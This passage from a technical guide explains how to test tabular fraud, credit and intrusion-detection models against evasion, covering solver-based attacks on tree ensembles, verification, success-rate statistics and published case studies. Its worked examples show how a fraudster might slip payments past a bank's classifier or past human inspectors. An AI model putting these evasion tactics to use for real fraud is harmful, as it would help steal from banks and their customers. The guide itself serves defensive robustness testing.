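l₃ ≤ p₁₀₀₀ ≤ 1 − l₄

**Decision.** With S for the points from the `sum24` tree, which has leaf variables of its own, the payment goes through if

10l₁ + 30l₂ + 20l₃ + 35l₄ + S + 20 < 60

**Size of the change.** To get into another interval, the amount only has to move to the nearest edge. From $900, that means a move of 650, 390, 0 or 100, depending on the interval, if the odd cent needed to get below a threshold is ignored. The program can write this distance as

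260p₂₅₀ + 390p₅₁₀ + 100(1 − p₁₀₀₀)

It adds a similar expression for `sum24` and minimises the total.

#### Adding the validity rules

As it stands, the program finds an impossible payment. It leaves the amount at $900 and lowers `sum24` from 1,400 to 1,029.99, which gives 55 points.

To exclude invalid records, the tester adds the validity rules as further constraints. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a category stored as K yes-or-no columns, of which exactly one must be 1. If pᵢ is 1 when column i is 0, and 0 when column i is 1, the rule is p₁ + … + p_K = K − 1. For a feature the attacker cannot change, the tester fixes its threshold variables at their original values.

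To enforce the rule that `sum24` equals the amount plus 500, the program also needs variables for the two sums themselves and inequalities that keep each sum inside its chosen interval. With these added, it finds the $529.99 payment.

Rules that multiply features together are harder to encode, because the program has to be linear. If the interest rate and term don't change, the monthly instalment on a loan is a fixed share of the loan amount, so a linear constraint can express it. If the applicant can also choose the term, the tester can run the program once for each term on offer.

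The program can minimise the attacker's costs instead of a distance. Kantchelian and colleagues allow a separate price for changing each feature, so the tester could enter the $40 the thief pays for a known device.

#### Why it can take too long

Thirty features with ten thresholds each give 11³⁰ boxes, or more than 10³¹. A solver rules out large groups of boxes together, but Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input gets the other decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every ensemble.

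The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a tree ensemble in which each tree checks one condition of the puzzle. A tree adds 1 point if its condition holds and otherwise subtracts as many points as there are trees. The total is positive only if every condition holds, so a fast way to find an input with a positive score would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

Ordinary ensembles are often much easier than this worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues solved the program for an ensemble of 1,000 trees that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. But for a version they trained to resist attacks, the solver had not finished after a day.

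*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) ran the same kind of program on tabular data, including German credit records and the IEEE-CIS payments. Solving time grew exponentially, or nearly so, with the depth and number of trees. Boosted ensembles such as XGBoost were generally about ten times faster to check than random forests, though the models also differed in size.

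An ordinary random forest classified 77% of the payments correctly, but the solver could confirm only 10% as both correct and safe from the permitted changes. For three kinds of model trained for robustness, it could confirm 73% to 78%. The forest's result is surprising because Gerlach and colleagues had chosen the size of the changes so that about one in ten of a forest's correct predictions would be open to attack. They chose it using separately tuned forests, so robustness may vary a lot from one trained forest to another.

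### Faster answers that may leave a gap

If a bank only wants to know whether any change up to a certain size evades the classifier, it may not need to find the exact smallest change, and a faster calculation may be enough.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) starts with a single tree, which is easy to check. Each leaf has its own box, so the program measures the distance from the record to every box with the wrong decision and takes the shortest. In an ensemble, the record reaches one leaf in every tree, so the program has to find a set of leaves, one per tree, whose boxes all share a common region. It can check this pair by pair, because if every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a common region.

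For an ensemble of K trees with n leaves each that uses d features, the number of steps grows no faster than the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, the first expression is 8¹⁰⁰, but if the ensemble uses only two features, the second is 1,600², or about 2.6 million. An ensemble with many trees can therefore be manageable if it uses very few features.

For larger problems, the program divides the trees into small groups. It finds the most that each group could move the score towards the wrong decision, then adds up these amounts as if the groups were independent. The sum may combine leaves that no record could reach together, so it can overstate how far the score could move but never understate it. If the sum is too small to change the decision, no evasion exists within the limit. If it is large enough, an evasion may or may not exist, and the program can merge groups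 to get a tighter bound.

Attacks err in the opposite direction, because there may be a closer evasion than the one they find. Chen and colleagues compared both with the exact answer on XGBoost models, with features scaled from 0 to 1. These are average distances to the nearest evasion:

| Dataset | Found by an attack | Exact | Guaranteed minimum | Time for exact answer | Time for guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
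| diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.06 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| covtype | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 355 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| HIGGS | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
| webspam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The exact averages for covtype and HIGGS come from 50 records and the other figures from 500, so the comparison is rough for those two datasets. On webspam, the attack overestimated the distance by a factor of about 35. The guaranteed minimum was too low by about a third, a much smaller error that doesn't overstate the model's robustness.

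*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a later tool that tightens both the upper and lower bounds on an ensemble's highest possible score. It builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time, always extending the most promising combination. The tester can stop at any moment and get an upper bound on the score, usually with an actual record that scores close to it. On randomly generated problems, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as the method of Chen and colleagues, and reached that method's best bound sooner in at least 90% of cases.

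Veritas also applies rules during the search, dropping a partial combination as soon as no valid record could reach it. The rules can require, for example, that exactly one of several columns be 1 or that at most k features change.

### Glitches

The bank flags payments just below $510 and payments of $530 or more, but lets those in between through. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study such narrow gaps, which they call glitches, in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*. Their example is a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

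The definition uses three records, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ only in one feature i, whose value rises from each to the next. The output f(x) must be either lower than both of its neighbours' outputs or higher than both. The three records form an α-glitch if

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻| ≥ α

The numerator is the smaller of the two jumps, and the denominator is the distance over which they happen. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the ratio in the grades example is 1 / 0.1 = 10. A model that obeys a monotonicity rule for a feature can't have glitches along that feature. A model without glitches can still break the rule, because its output may move in the wrong direction and never return, or return only over a wide range.

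Chandra and colleagues proved that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch of a given sharpness is NP-complete, even if no tree is more than four questions deep. Their tool, Vikriti, extends the program of Kantchelian and colleagues. It makes three copies of the variables, one for each record, and requires the records to agree on every feature but one. The middle record must get a different decision from the other two. The solver looks for the sharpest glitch that meets these constraints.

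With a limit of 5,000 seconds, Vikriti found a glitch in all 15 models tested, but in five cases time ran out before it could confirm that it had found the sharpest one. A search close to sampled test records in ten of the models found 177 glitches, compared with 5,440 cases where a small change altered the prediction. Many of those 5,440 changes were expected because nearby training records also had different labels.

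One of the glitches was in a model that Chandra and colleagues had trained to detect breast cancer. As a measure of deformity in the cells rose slightly, the predicted risk of cancer dropped sharply and then jumped back up. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. The researchers suspect that most glitches arise where the training data is sparse, but they haven't tested this. Their program has no validity rules, so some glitches may involve records that could not exist.

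The gap in the payment model doesn't fit the definition, because `amount` and `sum24` change together. With `sum24` fixed at 1,020, the dip in the score isn't narrow, since it runs from $510 to $1,000. Chandra and colleagues leave glitches that involve several features at once to later work. A tester looking for such glitches in payments should therefore test changes that a thief can make.

### What a proof covers

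The box check proves that no payment from $530 to $900 goes through if the thief uses the new device on the same day. The proof covers one record, one version of the model and one set of permitted changes.

The permitted changes don't include switching to the victim's phone, which takes 20 points off the score and lets the full $900 through at 45. The changes allowed in published proofs can also be tiny. On the IEEE-CIS payments, Gerlach and colleagues allowed each feature to change by about 0.00015, far too little to turn a new device into a known one.

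A proof also no longer applies once the bank retrains the model. For example, if retraining moved the threshold on `sum24` from 1,030 to 1,100, every payment from $510 to just under $600 would go through.

The proof also does not apply to other records. If an account's earlier payments that day total $50, a fraudulent $900 payment from a new device has a `sum24` of 950 and scores 55, so the model misses it without any change to the record.

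Some methods examine the whole model instead of one record. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many boxes have a partner with a very different score, reachable by changing only certain features. Its tool, XCount, aims to come within 10% of the true number with 90% confidence. XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes each, compared with 721 for the best other tool tested. It counts every box equally, including those that no real payment falls into, so a low count doesn't mean that few customers or thieves are affected.

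These proofs don't use the true label of a changed record. They guarantee only that the prediction stays the same, and that prediction can be wrong, as with the certified digit reader.

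## Running the test and reading the numbers

A search produces many changed records, some of which the classifier gets wrong. Before computing a success rate, the tester has to check that only the deliberate changes affected the decisions, and decide which records count as successes and what total to divide by.

### Setting up the run

The tester should attack a copy of the whole decision pipeline: the code that computes the features, the model, the threshold and any separate rules that can block a payment. The copy must not keep a record of the test payments. Suppose the tester submits the thief's $900 payment and the copy adds it to the account's history. When the tester submits the same payment again, `sum24` is 2,300, `n24` is 4 and the device counts as known, so the score drops from 77 to 66 although the tester changed nothing.

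Submitting unchanged records twice is an easy way to catch such faults. The tester should compare the scores as well as the decisions, since the bank flags the payment whether it scores 77 or 66. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* reports this check on three models, and every unchanged row got the same prediction both times. Some models contain randomness, though, so a search of thousands of queries may find an "evasion" by luck. Scoring each apparent evasion several times guards against this.

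The model version has to stay fixed too. The same researchers used one named weights file for their tests of TabPFN-2.5, because a software update could have changed the default model. With a foundation model, the tester also needs to fix the labelled example rows, because they affect every prediction.

The test starts from a random sample of labelled frauds held out from training. The tester first scores them unchanged, then perturbs only the ones the model catches. The sample should also include legitimate payments, which the tester leaves unchanged to measure how many honest customers the model blocks.

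Every attempt goes into a log, including the failures, because the success rate needs them in its denominator. The entry for the thief's switch to the victim's phone might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | `new_device` from 1 to 0; everything else as before |
| What supposedly happened | The thief paid from the victim's phone |
| Validity rules | All satisfied |
| Correct prediction | Flag, because the thief has no right to the money |
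| Score and decision before | 77, flagged |
| Score and decision after | 52, goes through |
| Cost to the thief | $40 |
| Search | Sweep over devices, 1 query |
| Versions | Model, threshold, feature code and rule list |

Zeng and colleagues also log the random seed, the running time and any rules that a changed record broke. If most of the invalid records break the same rule, either the search handles that rule badly or the rule is wrong.

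### From changed decisions to a success rate

Suppose a bank runs the test on 1,000 frauds:

| Result | Payments |
|---|---|
| Frauds in the sample | 1,000 |
| Caught before the attack | 800 |
| Caught before, missed after the attack | 500 |
| Caught before, missed after the attack, and the changed record is valid | 200 |

The attack success rate is 200/800 = 25%. The model still catches 600 of the 1,000 frauds, so detection falls from 80% to 60%. The second figure is the robust accuracy on frauds, and the two are linked:

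robust accuracy = accuracy before the attack × (1 − attack success rate) = 80% × 75% = 60%

A tester who ignored validity would report 500/800 = 62.5%, which includes 300 payments that no thief could make. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid record as correctly classified, which gives the same 60% as above. But those 300 payments are not necessarily safe, because a better search might have found valid records instead.

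The denominator needs as much care as the numerator. Kireev and colleagues describe their success rate as a share of the correctly classified records, but their formula, read literally, divides by the whole test set, which in this example would give 200/1,000 = 20%. Zeng and colleagues use a third ratio, the filtered success rate, which is the share of changed predictions that come from valid records, here 200/500 = 40%. This ratio measures how well the attack follows the rules and is of little use for judging the model. An attack that changed only one prediction, using a valid record, would score 100%.

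Multiplying separate rates can also mislead. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) measures the success of plausible attacks by multiplying the success rate by the share of records that are not outliers. The result is correct if that share is calculated only among the successful records. In the 2021 loan experiment by Simonetto and colleagues, multiplying the 61.7% of loans with a valid record by the 22.0% with a wrong decision gives 13.6%, but the attack achieved both at once for only 9.9%. With a complete log, the tester can directly count the cases that meet both conditions.

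#### How far to trust the percentage

Another sample of 1,000 frauds would have given a slightly different result. For s successes in n trials, with p = s/n, the Wilson interval estimates the range that the true rate plausibly lies in:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 200 successes in 800 trials, the range is about 22% to 28%.

Small tests give much wider ranges. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), a study of attacks on models that read images and text, reports results from 100 attempts per model. Its best method succeeded 85% of the time against one model, with an interval of 76.7% to 90.7%. Rival methods succeeded 81% and 84% of the time, too close to 85% for the test to separate them, and the paper advises caution about such differences.

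Fraud is rare, so even a large dataset can leave few frauds to test on. Zeng and colleagues sampled a tenth of a dataset of 284,807 card payments and tested on a fifth of that sample. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, this leaves about ten frauds. If an attack got five of the ten past a model, the 95% confidence interval for the evasion rate would run from 24% to 76%.

If an attack fails in all 300 trials, its true success rate could still be above zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so a rate of nearly 1% is still compatible with the result. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper limit.

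These calculations assume independent trials. Repeating a search with three random seeds on 800 payments does not produce 2,400 independent trials, because a payment that is easy to disguise once is probably easy every time. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, ran each method with three seeds, took the majority result for each image and calculated the interval from the number of images. The payments themselves may not be independent either, for example if one gang made 300 of a bank's 800 fraudulent payments in the same way.

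When two models face the same frauds, comparing their intervals wastes information. Suppose both models catch the same 800 frauds before the attack. The attack then gets 170 past both, 30 past only the first model and 10 past only the second. The success rates are 25% and 22.5%, and their intervals overlap. But the 760 payments with the same result on both models don't show which model is more robust. If the models were equally robust, the other 40 would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen only about 0.2% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which *ARMOR++* also uses.

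None of this corrects for a weak search. The interval of 22% to 28% is for this attack's success rate, and a stronger attack might succeed on half the payments.

### What random changes achieve

Some records lie so close to the threshold that almost any change can move them across it. To see how much the search contributes, the tester also makes random valid changes to the same 800 frauds, within the same limits. If 40 of them evade the classifier, random changes account for 5 of the 25 percentage points, and the search adds the other 20.

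The 5 points still belong in the success rate, because a payment that gets through after a random change is still an evasion. It is arguably more worrying, since the thief needs no skill. The comparison helps diagnose the weakness. If random changes succeed almost as often as the search, the model is unstable in general.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* used such a control in its evasion tests on two sets of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate each target model's probabilities and ran a gradient search of 50 steps on the copy. They then tried the results on the target. For the control, they added a random number between −ε and ε to every feature, where ε was also the limit for the attack. They used only rows that the target had classified correctly and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows how far the attack's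 success rate exceeded that of the noise, in percentage points:

| Target | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 at ε = 0.20 | 54.3 at ε = 0.30 |
| TabICL | 35.1 at ε = 0.05, but 0.6 at ε = 0.50 | 0.1 at ε = 0.05, but 51.4 at ε = 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 38.5 at ε = 0.30 | 52.0 at ε = 0.10 |

The TabICL results show why the random-noise control is useful. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack with the largest limit on changes often fooled TabICL, but random noise did so almost as often. Without the control, a reader would credit the search with a success that came mostly from the size of the changes. On N-BaIoT, by contrast, the search mattered most at the largest limit.

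The comparison probably makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is. A gradient attack can push every feature to the limit, while uniform noise usually changes them by less. If the attack pushes every feature that far, its overall change is about 1.7 times the typical size of the noise. Adding either +ε or −ε to each feature at random would be a stricter control. The attack could also change every feature, and real attackers may do worse if they can't.

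The random control should also get as many attempts as the search. Suppose one in 1,000 valid changes to a payment evades the model. A single random change will almost certainly fail, but 10,000 of them will almost certainly include a success. If MOEVA succeeds using 10,000 queries, comparing it with one random change gives little evidence of whether its search is better than random sampling.

### How validity rules change the verdict

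The 300 impossible payments in the example show how much depends on the treatment of invalid records. Zeng and colleagues built the FraudBench benchmark to measure this. They kept the model, the data split and the distance limit the same and changed only how the attack dealt with the rules. The first version ignored the rules. The second discarded invalid records after the attack finished. The third repaired the main rule violations after every step, and the fourth also restricted the attack to fields that a real attacker could influence.

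They measured performance by PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model ranks frauds above other cases. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of frauds in the data. These are the results for a neural network under CAPGD, averaged over three runs:

| Treatment of the rules | Loans: PR-AUC | Loans: valid changed predictions | IEEE-CIS payments: PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS payments: valid changed predictions |
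|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – |
| Ignored | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Checked afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0 |
| Enforced at every step | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 |
| Enforced, and only mutable fields changed | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 |

Checking the records after the attack makes both models look almost unaffected by it. No altered payment record passed the check, so the 0.433 can only come from unaltered records. It reflects the attack's failure to produce valid payments, which a tester could easily mistake for robustness.

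PR-AUC alone isn't enough either, because on the loans it is 0.105 both when the attack ignores the rules and when it follows all of them, although only the second attack produces many valid changed predictions. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both kinds of measure. Their counts include any changed prediction, whether or not the model was right before, so they are not attack success rates. The loan test set had about 26,800 records, so a count of 2,832.3 is roughly 11% of them.

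How the rules were handled also affected which model performed best. Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack on a neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble that averages those two with a logistic regression. On the loans, XGBoost had the highest PR-AUC when the attack ignored the rules. When they discarded invalid records afterwards, the ensemble came first, with 0.367 against 0.360. Yet the ensemble had 2,836.3 changed predictions in the benchmark, and XGBoost had only 290.3. On the IEEE-CIS payments, the neural network went from first to last and XGBoost from last to first.

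Repairing records at the end causes a milder version of the same problem. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) ran two gradient attacks on four datasets and corrected the altered records only after each attack had finished. With a limit of 0.1, the correction lowered the success rate of the one-step attack by 12.2 percentage points and that of the many-step attack by 15.8. The paper describes this result as a property of its repair procedure. An attack that follows the rules while it searches might recover some of the lost success.

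### Averaging attacks or taking the strongest

Most testers run several attacks and then have to combine the results. Suppose the 200 valid evasions in the bank's test came from three searches:

| Search | Payments that got through |
|---|---|
| Sweep | 60 |
| CAPGD | 120 |
| MOEVA | 150 |
| At least one of the three | 200 |

The average success rate is 110/800, or about 14%. The best single search achieves 150/800, or about 19%, and taking the strongest result for each payment gives 25%. The 25% figure is the right one for robust accuracy, because a payment is robust only if every attack on it fails. If the tester adds a fourth search that never works, the average drops to about 10%, although the model has not changed.

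This happens in AURORA, the testing tool by Silva and colleagues. It calculates a robustness score from three percentages:

score = 100 − (targeted success rate + changed predictions + relative loss of accuracy) / 3

The first measures how often an attack obtains the particular class it aims for. The tool discounts the first two percentages if the changed records are implausibly far from the originals. Silva and colleagues scored their network traffic model, built with CatBoost, in four ways:

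| Attacks used | Average over attacks | Strongest attack for each goal |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the type rules | 65, "robust" | 13, "not robust" |
| Ignore the type rules | 83, "very robust" | 73, "robust" |

The average score of 65 includes ZOO, an attack that never works on this model. Without ZOO, the average would be roughly 54. The score of 13 depends on a single strong attack, A2PM, so adding weak attacks cannot raise it. However, AURORA picks the strongest attack for each goal, not for each record, so it can miss connections that only a weaker attack gets past the classifier.

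The score of 73 is harder to interpret. The discount cut HopSkipJump's success rate with impossible records from 100% to 0.14%. The share of changed predictions was 0.12% after the discount. The relative loss of accuracy isn't discounted, so it stayed at 81.07%. The score is therefore 100 − (0.14 + 0.12 + 81.07)/3 ≈ 73. It would have been about 12 if the impossible records had counted in full, and almost 100 if they had not counted at all. Because the reported score falls between two very different values, it makes more sense to count valid and invalid records separately.

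Taking the strongest result per record assumes an attacker who knows which change will work. The payment thief gets only one attempt, so the tester should also report how often a single change, chosen without querying the model, gets past the classifier. The 25% is the share of payments for which some change works, and the second figure is how often the thief would find one that does.

#### More than one budget

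Any success rate also depends on how much the attacker may change or spend. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that an attack can do well at one limit and badly at another, and describes curves that cover a range of limits. In the bank's test, suppose 10% of the payments get through when the thief can spend nothing, 15% with a budget of $20 and 25% with $40. The average height of this curve summarises it in one number. For budgets ε₁ to εₘ with success rates y₁ to yₘ:

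average = [Σ (yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁)/2 × (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ)] / (εₘ − ε₁)

In this example, the average is (12.5 × 20 + 20 × 20)/40 = 16.25%. The average is convenient for ranking models, but it treats every budget as equally likely. If known devices cost thieves $40, the bank should use the 25% figure for that budget.

### Untouched records and duplicates

A model that flags every payment has an attack success rate of zero. It would look perfect in a test that contained only frauds, but no bank could use it. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, show a similar problem in a real model. They compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that reads each network connection as a line of text. When they trained both on one network and tested them on another, each caught 87% of the attacks, so a test on attacks alone would have scored them equally. But RoBERTa also flagged 78%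 of the harmless connections, compared with 27% for XGBoost.

For their evasion test, they therefore combined 15,000 altered attacks with 15,000 untouched harmless connections. The alteration moved each attack x part of the way towards μ, the average harmless connection:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ

At ε = 0 nothing changes, and at ε = 1 every changeable feature takes the average harmless value. They kept features such as the protocol fixed and corrected impossible values such as negative or fractional packet counts. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

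| Strength ε | XGBoost, F1 | RoBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 0.2 | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| 0.4 | 0.820 | 0.888 |
| 0.7 | 0.655 | 0.925 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.996 |

XGBoost still flagged 0.57% of harmless connections and RoBERTa still flagged 0.81%, so this time RoBERTa was not simply flagging everything. The equal mix of attacks and harmless traffic makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in real use. Attacks make up about 4% of the traffic in the original data, and at that rate only about 84% of RoBERTa's alarms on unaltered traffic would be correct, instead of 99%.

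The last row of the table is worthless as a comparison, even though it looks decisive. At full strength, all 15,000 attacks had moved to the same point, so each model made one decision and the test counted it 15,000 times. Atif and Ali noticed this by counting distinct records, and they base no claims on that row. Even at the lower strengths, there were only 8,350 distinct records. A tester should make the same count before calculating an interval, because repeated copies of a record add no information about the model.

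XGBoost's results also go up and down as strength increases. It does better at a strength of 0.4 than at 0.2 because the test moves every attack by exactly the set strength. A real attacker who could reach 0.4 could also stop at 0.2, where XGBoost caught only 45% of the attacks. Against an attacker who can choose any strength up to 0.4, its F1 could therefore be at most 0.619.

RoBERTa did much better than XGBoost against this attack, but the result comes from one training run, and the attack was not tailored to either model. The figures are neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness. Real attackers may be unable to produce some of the altered traffic, which would mean fewer evasions, while a search aimed at each model could find more. Atif and Ali give the first reason for calling their figures an upper bound, but it implies that the figures may understate robustness.

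### Counting money

A success rate gives a $100 payment the same weight as a $3,000 one. Suppose 150 of the bank's 200 evasions are payments of $100 and the other 50 are for $3,000. The attack then gets $165,000 through. If the 800 caught frauds were worth $400,000, the thieves recover 41% of the money with 25% of the payments. A second model might let through 240 of the 800, all of them for $100. The attack succeeds more often against this model, at 30%, but the bank loses only $24,000. These totals should use the payment amounts after the change.

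An average taken over only the successful attacks can rise even when a defence reduces the total loss. Kireev and colleagues define the attacker's utility as this kind of average. In the bank's test, ignoring the thieves' costs, it is 165,000/200 = $825. If the bank blocks all the $100 evasions, the average rises to $3,000, although the total loss falls to $150,000. Kireev and colleagues found that one defence for home loans raised the attacker's utility, but this means the profit per successful attack, and the total profit may not have risen. Dividing by all 800 attacked payments avoids the problem, since the bank's figure then falls from $206 to $188.

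Money totals are also less certain than success rates, because a few large payments dominate them. The Wilson formula doesn't apply to amounts, but the tester can use the bootstrap, as *ARMOR++* does for a weighted success rate. A program draws 800 payments at random from the 800 in the test, allowing repeats, and adds up the losses. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the totals gives the interval. For the $165,000 total, the interval is about $125,000 to $205,000, which is twice as wide relative to its estimate as the interval for the success rate.

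An experiment on purchases from an online shop shows that success and money can rank attacks differently. In *FRAUDability* (2023), the researchers inserted artificial frauds into customers' purchase histories and tested whether a detector noticed them. One strategy chose the changes that would stay hidden longest, and the other chose those that would steal most. With randomly chosen accounts, the results were:

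| Strategy | Frauds not detected | Average time to detection, on a scale of 0 to 10 | Stolen per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay hidden | 92.8% | 9.2 | €2,532 |
| Steal the most | 87.4% | 7.2 | €2,747 |

The second strategy is caught more often and sooner, but it takes 8% more money.

The researchers then let the attacker choose accounts. The attacker trained a model on the data of 1,921 other customers to predict how much could be stolen from an account, then attacked the 100 accounts with the highest predictions. For the second strategy, the share of undetected frauds rose only to about 91.5%, but the amount stolen rose to about €3,600 per account, 31% more than with random accounts. A bank that tests a random sample of accounts may therefore underestimate its losses to thieves who can pick their victims.

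## What such tests have found in credit, fraud and other decision models

Outsiders rarely get to test a company's working model and publish the result. Two teams did in 2020 and 2021. One tested a bank's overdraft system, and the other tested fraud checks at an unnamed business. The larger comparisons since then use public datasets, which let researchers compare many models but provide less evidence about what an attacker could do to a particular bank.

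### A bank's overdraft system

In 2020, the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas was using a random forest to decide whether customers could overdraw their accounts. Approvals took effect automatically, while an employee reviewed refusals and could overrule them. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested whether an attacker could change refused requests so that the system approved them.

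The forest had 500 trees and 46 features, 16 of which the attacker could change. A confidentiality agreement keeps the real features secret, but the paper gives similar examples. In these examples, a customer's debt ratio must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income, and only the bank can change a customer's risk level. A changed request also had to remain an overdraft.

Three existing attacks changed the decision on 17% to 80% of the requests they tried, but none of the changed requests obeyed the rules. An exact solver for tree ensembles, run on a public credit dataset with half as many features, had found no valid evasion after 20 hours.

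They therefore wrote their own search, CoEvA2, the forerunner of MOEVA. It also evolves a population of changed records, but it combines its four objectives into one number and tries to make that number as small as possible:

2 × risk score + distance from the original + 100 × (1 / overdraft amount) + 1,000 × rule violations

Each quantity is on a normalised scale. The weights reflect the bank's priorities: the rules matter most, then the amount of money at stake. The researchers ran the search on 4,000 requests that the system had correctly refused, and repeated it with some of the objectives removed:

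| Objectives used | Obeys the rules | Wrong decision | Both | Both, with an overdraft above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| All except the amount | 100% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0% |
| All except the distance | 0% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Rule violations only | 0% | 57.2% | 0% | 0% |

The search that ignored the overdraft amount had a slightly higher ordinary success rate than the full search, at 18.8% against 17.2%. But none of its evasions produced an overdraft above 1,000 currency units, the minimum the researchers considered relevant. The full search often raised the amount close to the maximum the system allowed.

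The result in the last row is odd, because the search's only objective was to obey the rules, yet it never found an example that did. CoEvA2 starts from random values for the mutable features, and Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that without the distance objective it moves too far from the original request, which was valid. MOEVA later avoided this by starting from copies of the original.

The 8.45% is about 340 requests, from which the search produced more than 13,000 valid evasions. Many of these are variants of the same request, so 13,000 is not the number of overdrafts the bank could lose. The test also counts an overdraft of 1,001 and one at the maximum as one success each, without adding up the amounts.

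The labels for refused overdrafts are less certain than those for thefts, because the bank never granted the overdrafts. It estimated whether each customer would have repaid from their later transactions. If a changed feature reflected a real improvement in the customer's finances, approval might have been correct.

### Fraud checks with an inspector in mind

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) adapted three attacks from image research, Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO, to fraud detection and used them against an XGBoost model. It gave detailed results for the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loan applications, and treated the risky applications as frauds.

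Their most basic change was to give the attacks the model's actual threshold. The model refused an application if its risk score exceeded 0.192, but the standard attacks assumed a threshold of 0.5. An attack that lowered a score from 0.70 to 0.45 would therefore stop and record a success, although the lender would still refuse the loan. Correcting the threshold raised each attack's successes from none to all 82 of the risky applications that the model had caught.

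Many of the first evasions relied on impossible values. For the HopSkipJump attack, 87% of the values broke a type rule, for example by putting a fraction in a yes-or-no field. Cartella and colleagues then made the attacks correct such values after every change, and the success rate stayed at 100%. It stayed there when they later also barred changes to four fields, including age and credit history.

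They also wanted the changes to escape a human inspector. For this they replaced the usual distance with

‖p × (αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv])‖

where p is the change to each feature, h is 1 if an inspector would check the feature and 0 otherwise, and v is the feature's importance to the model. The weights α and β set how much each part counts. If importance runs from 0 to 1, the formula multiplies a change by:

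| | Important to the model (v = 1) | Unimportant (v = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks it (h = 1) | α + β | α |
| Inspector ignores it (h = 0) | 0 | β |

The attack therefore tends to change features that influence the model but nobody checks. Changes to unimportant features, even unchecked ones, carry a penalty because they do little to help the attack.

This distance reduced the number of checked fields that Boundary Attack changed across the 82 applications from 592 to 214, or from about seven per application to fewer than three. The reduction was much smaller for the other two attacks. Cartella and colleagues assumed that inspectors would check ten of the 20 fields, but no inspector took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether a person would miss the changes.

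One evasion changed only the entry for the applicant's current account, from a balance below 200 marks to no account, and the risk score fell from 0.275 to 0.127. A lender that held the account would know the new entry was false.

#### Forty-four payments to a live system

Cartella and colleagues then attacked a fraud-detection system in commercial use. They built a surrogate model, used it to disguise 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted these to the real system. The system gave 35 of them lower risk scores than the originals and accepted six without a human check.

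Six out of 44 is 13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 27%. The researchers withheld all details of the system for security reasons. They give no result for random changes, so it isn't clear how much the search contributed. The attack might have done better with a larger safety margin. They suggest next aiming for a lower score on the surrogate, so that a disguised payment can still pass if the real system scores it somewhat higher.

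This is still unusually direct evidence, because the payments went through the company's own pipeline. The more recent FraudBench (2026) covers payments and loans, but its attacks target models that its researchers trained on public data.

### Similar accuracy, very different robustness

The widest comparison of neural networks comes from Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*. They looked for public datasets with real data, two classes and known relations between features, and found only five that qualified. On each one they trained five kinds of network and attacked them with CAA. The figures show the share of the attacked class, such as bad loans or phishing addresses, that the networks caught:

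| Dataset | Before the attack | After the attack | Most robust | Least robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD) | 66.4% to 69.5% | 0.0% to 53.6% | STG | RLN |
| Phishing (URL) | 92.5% to 94.4% | 8.9% to 58.0% | STG | TabTransformer |
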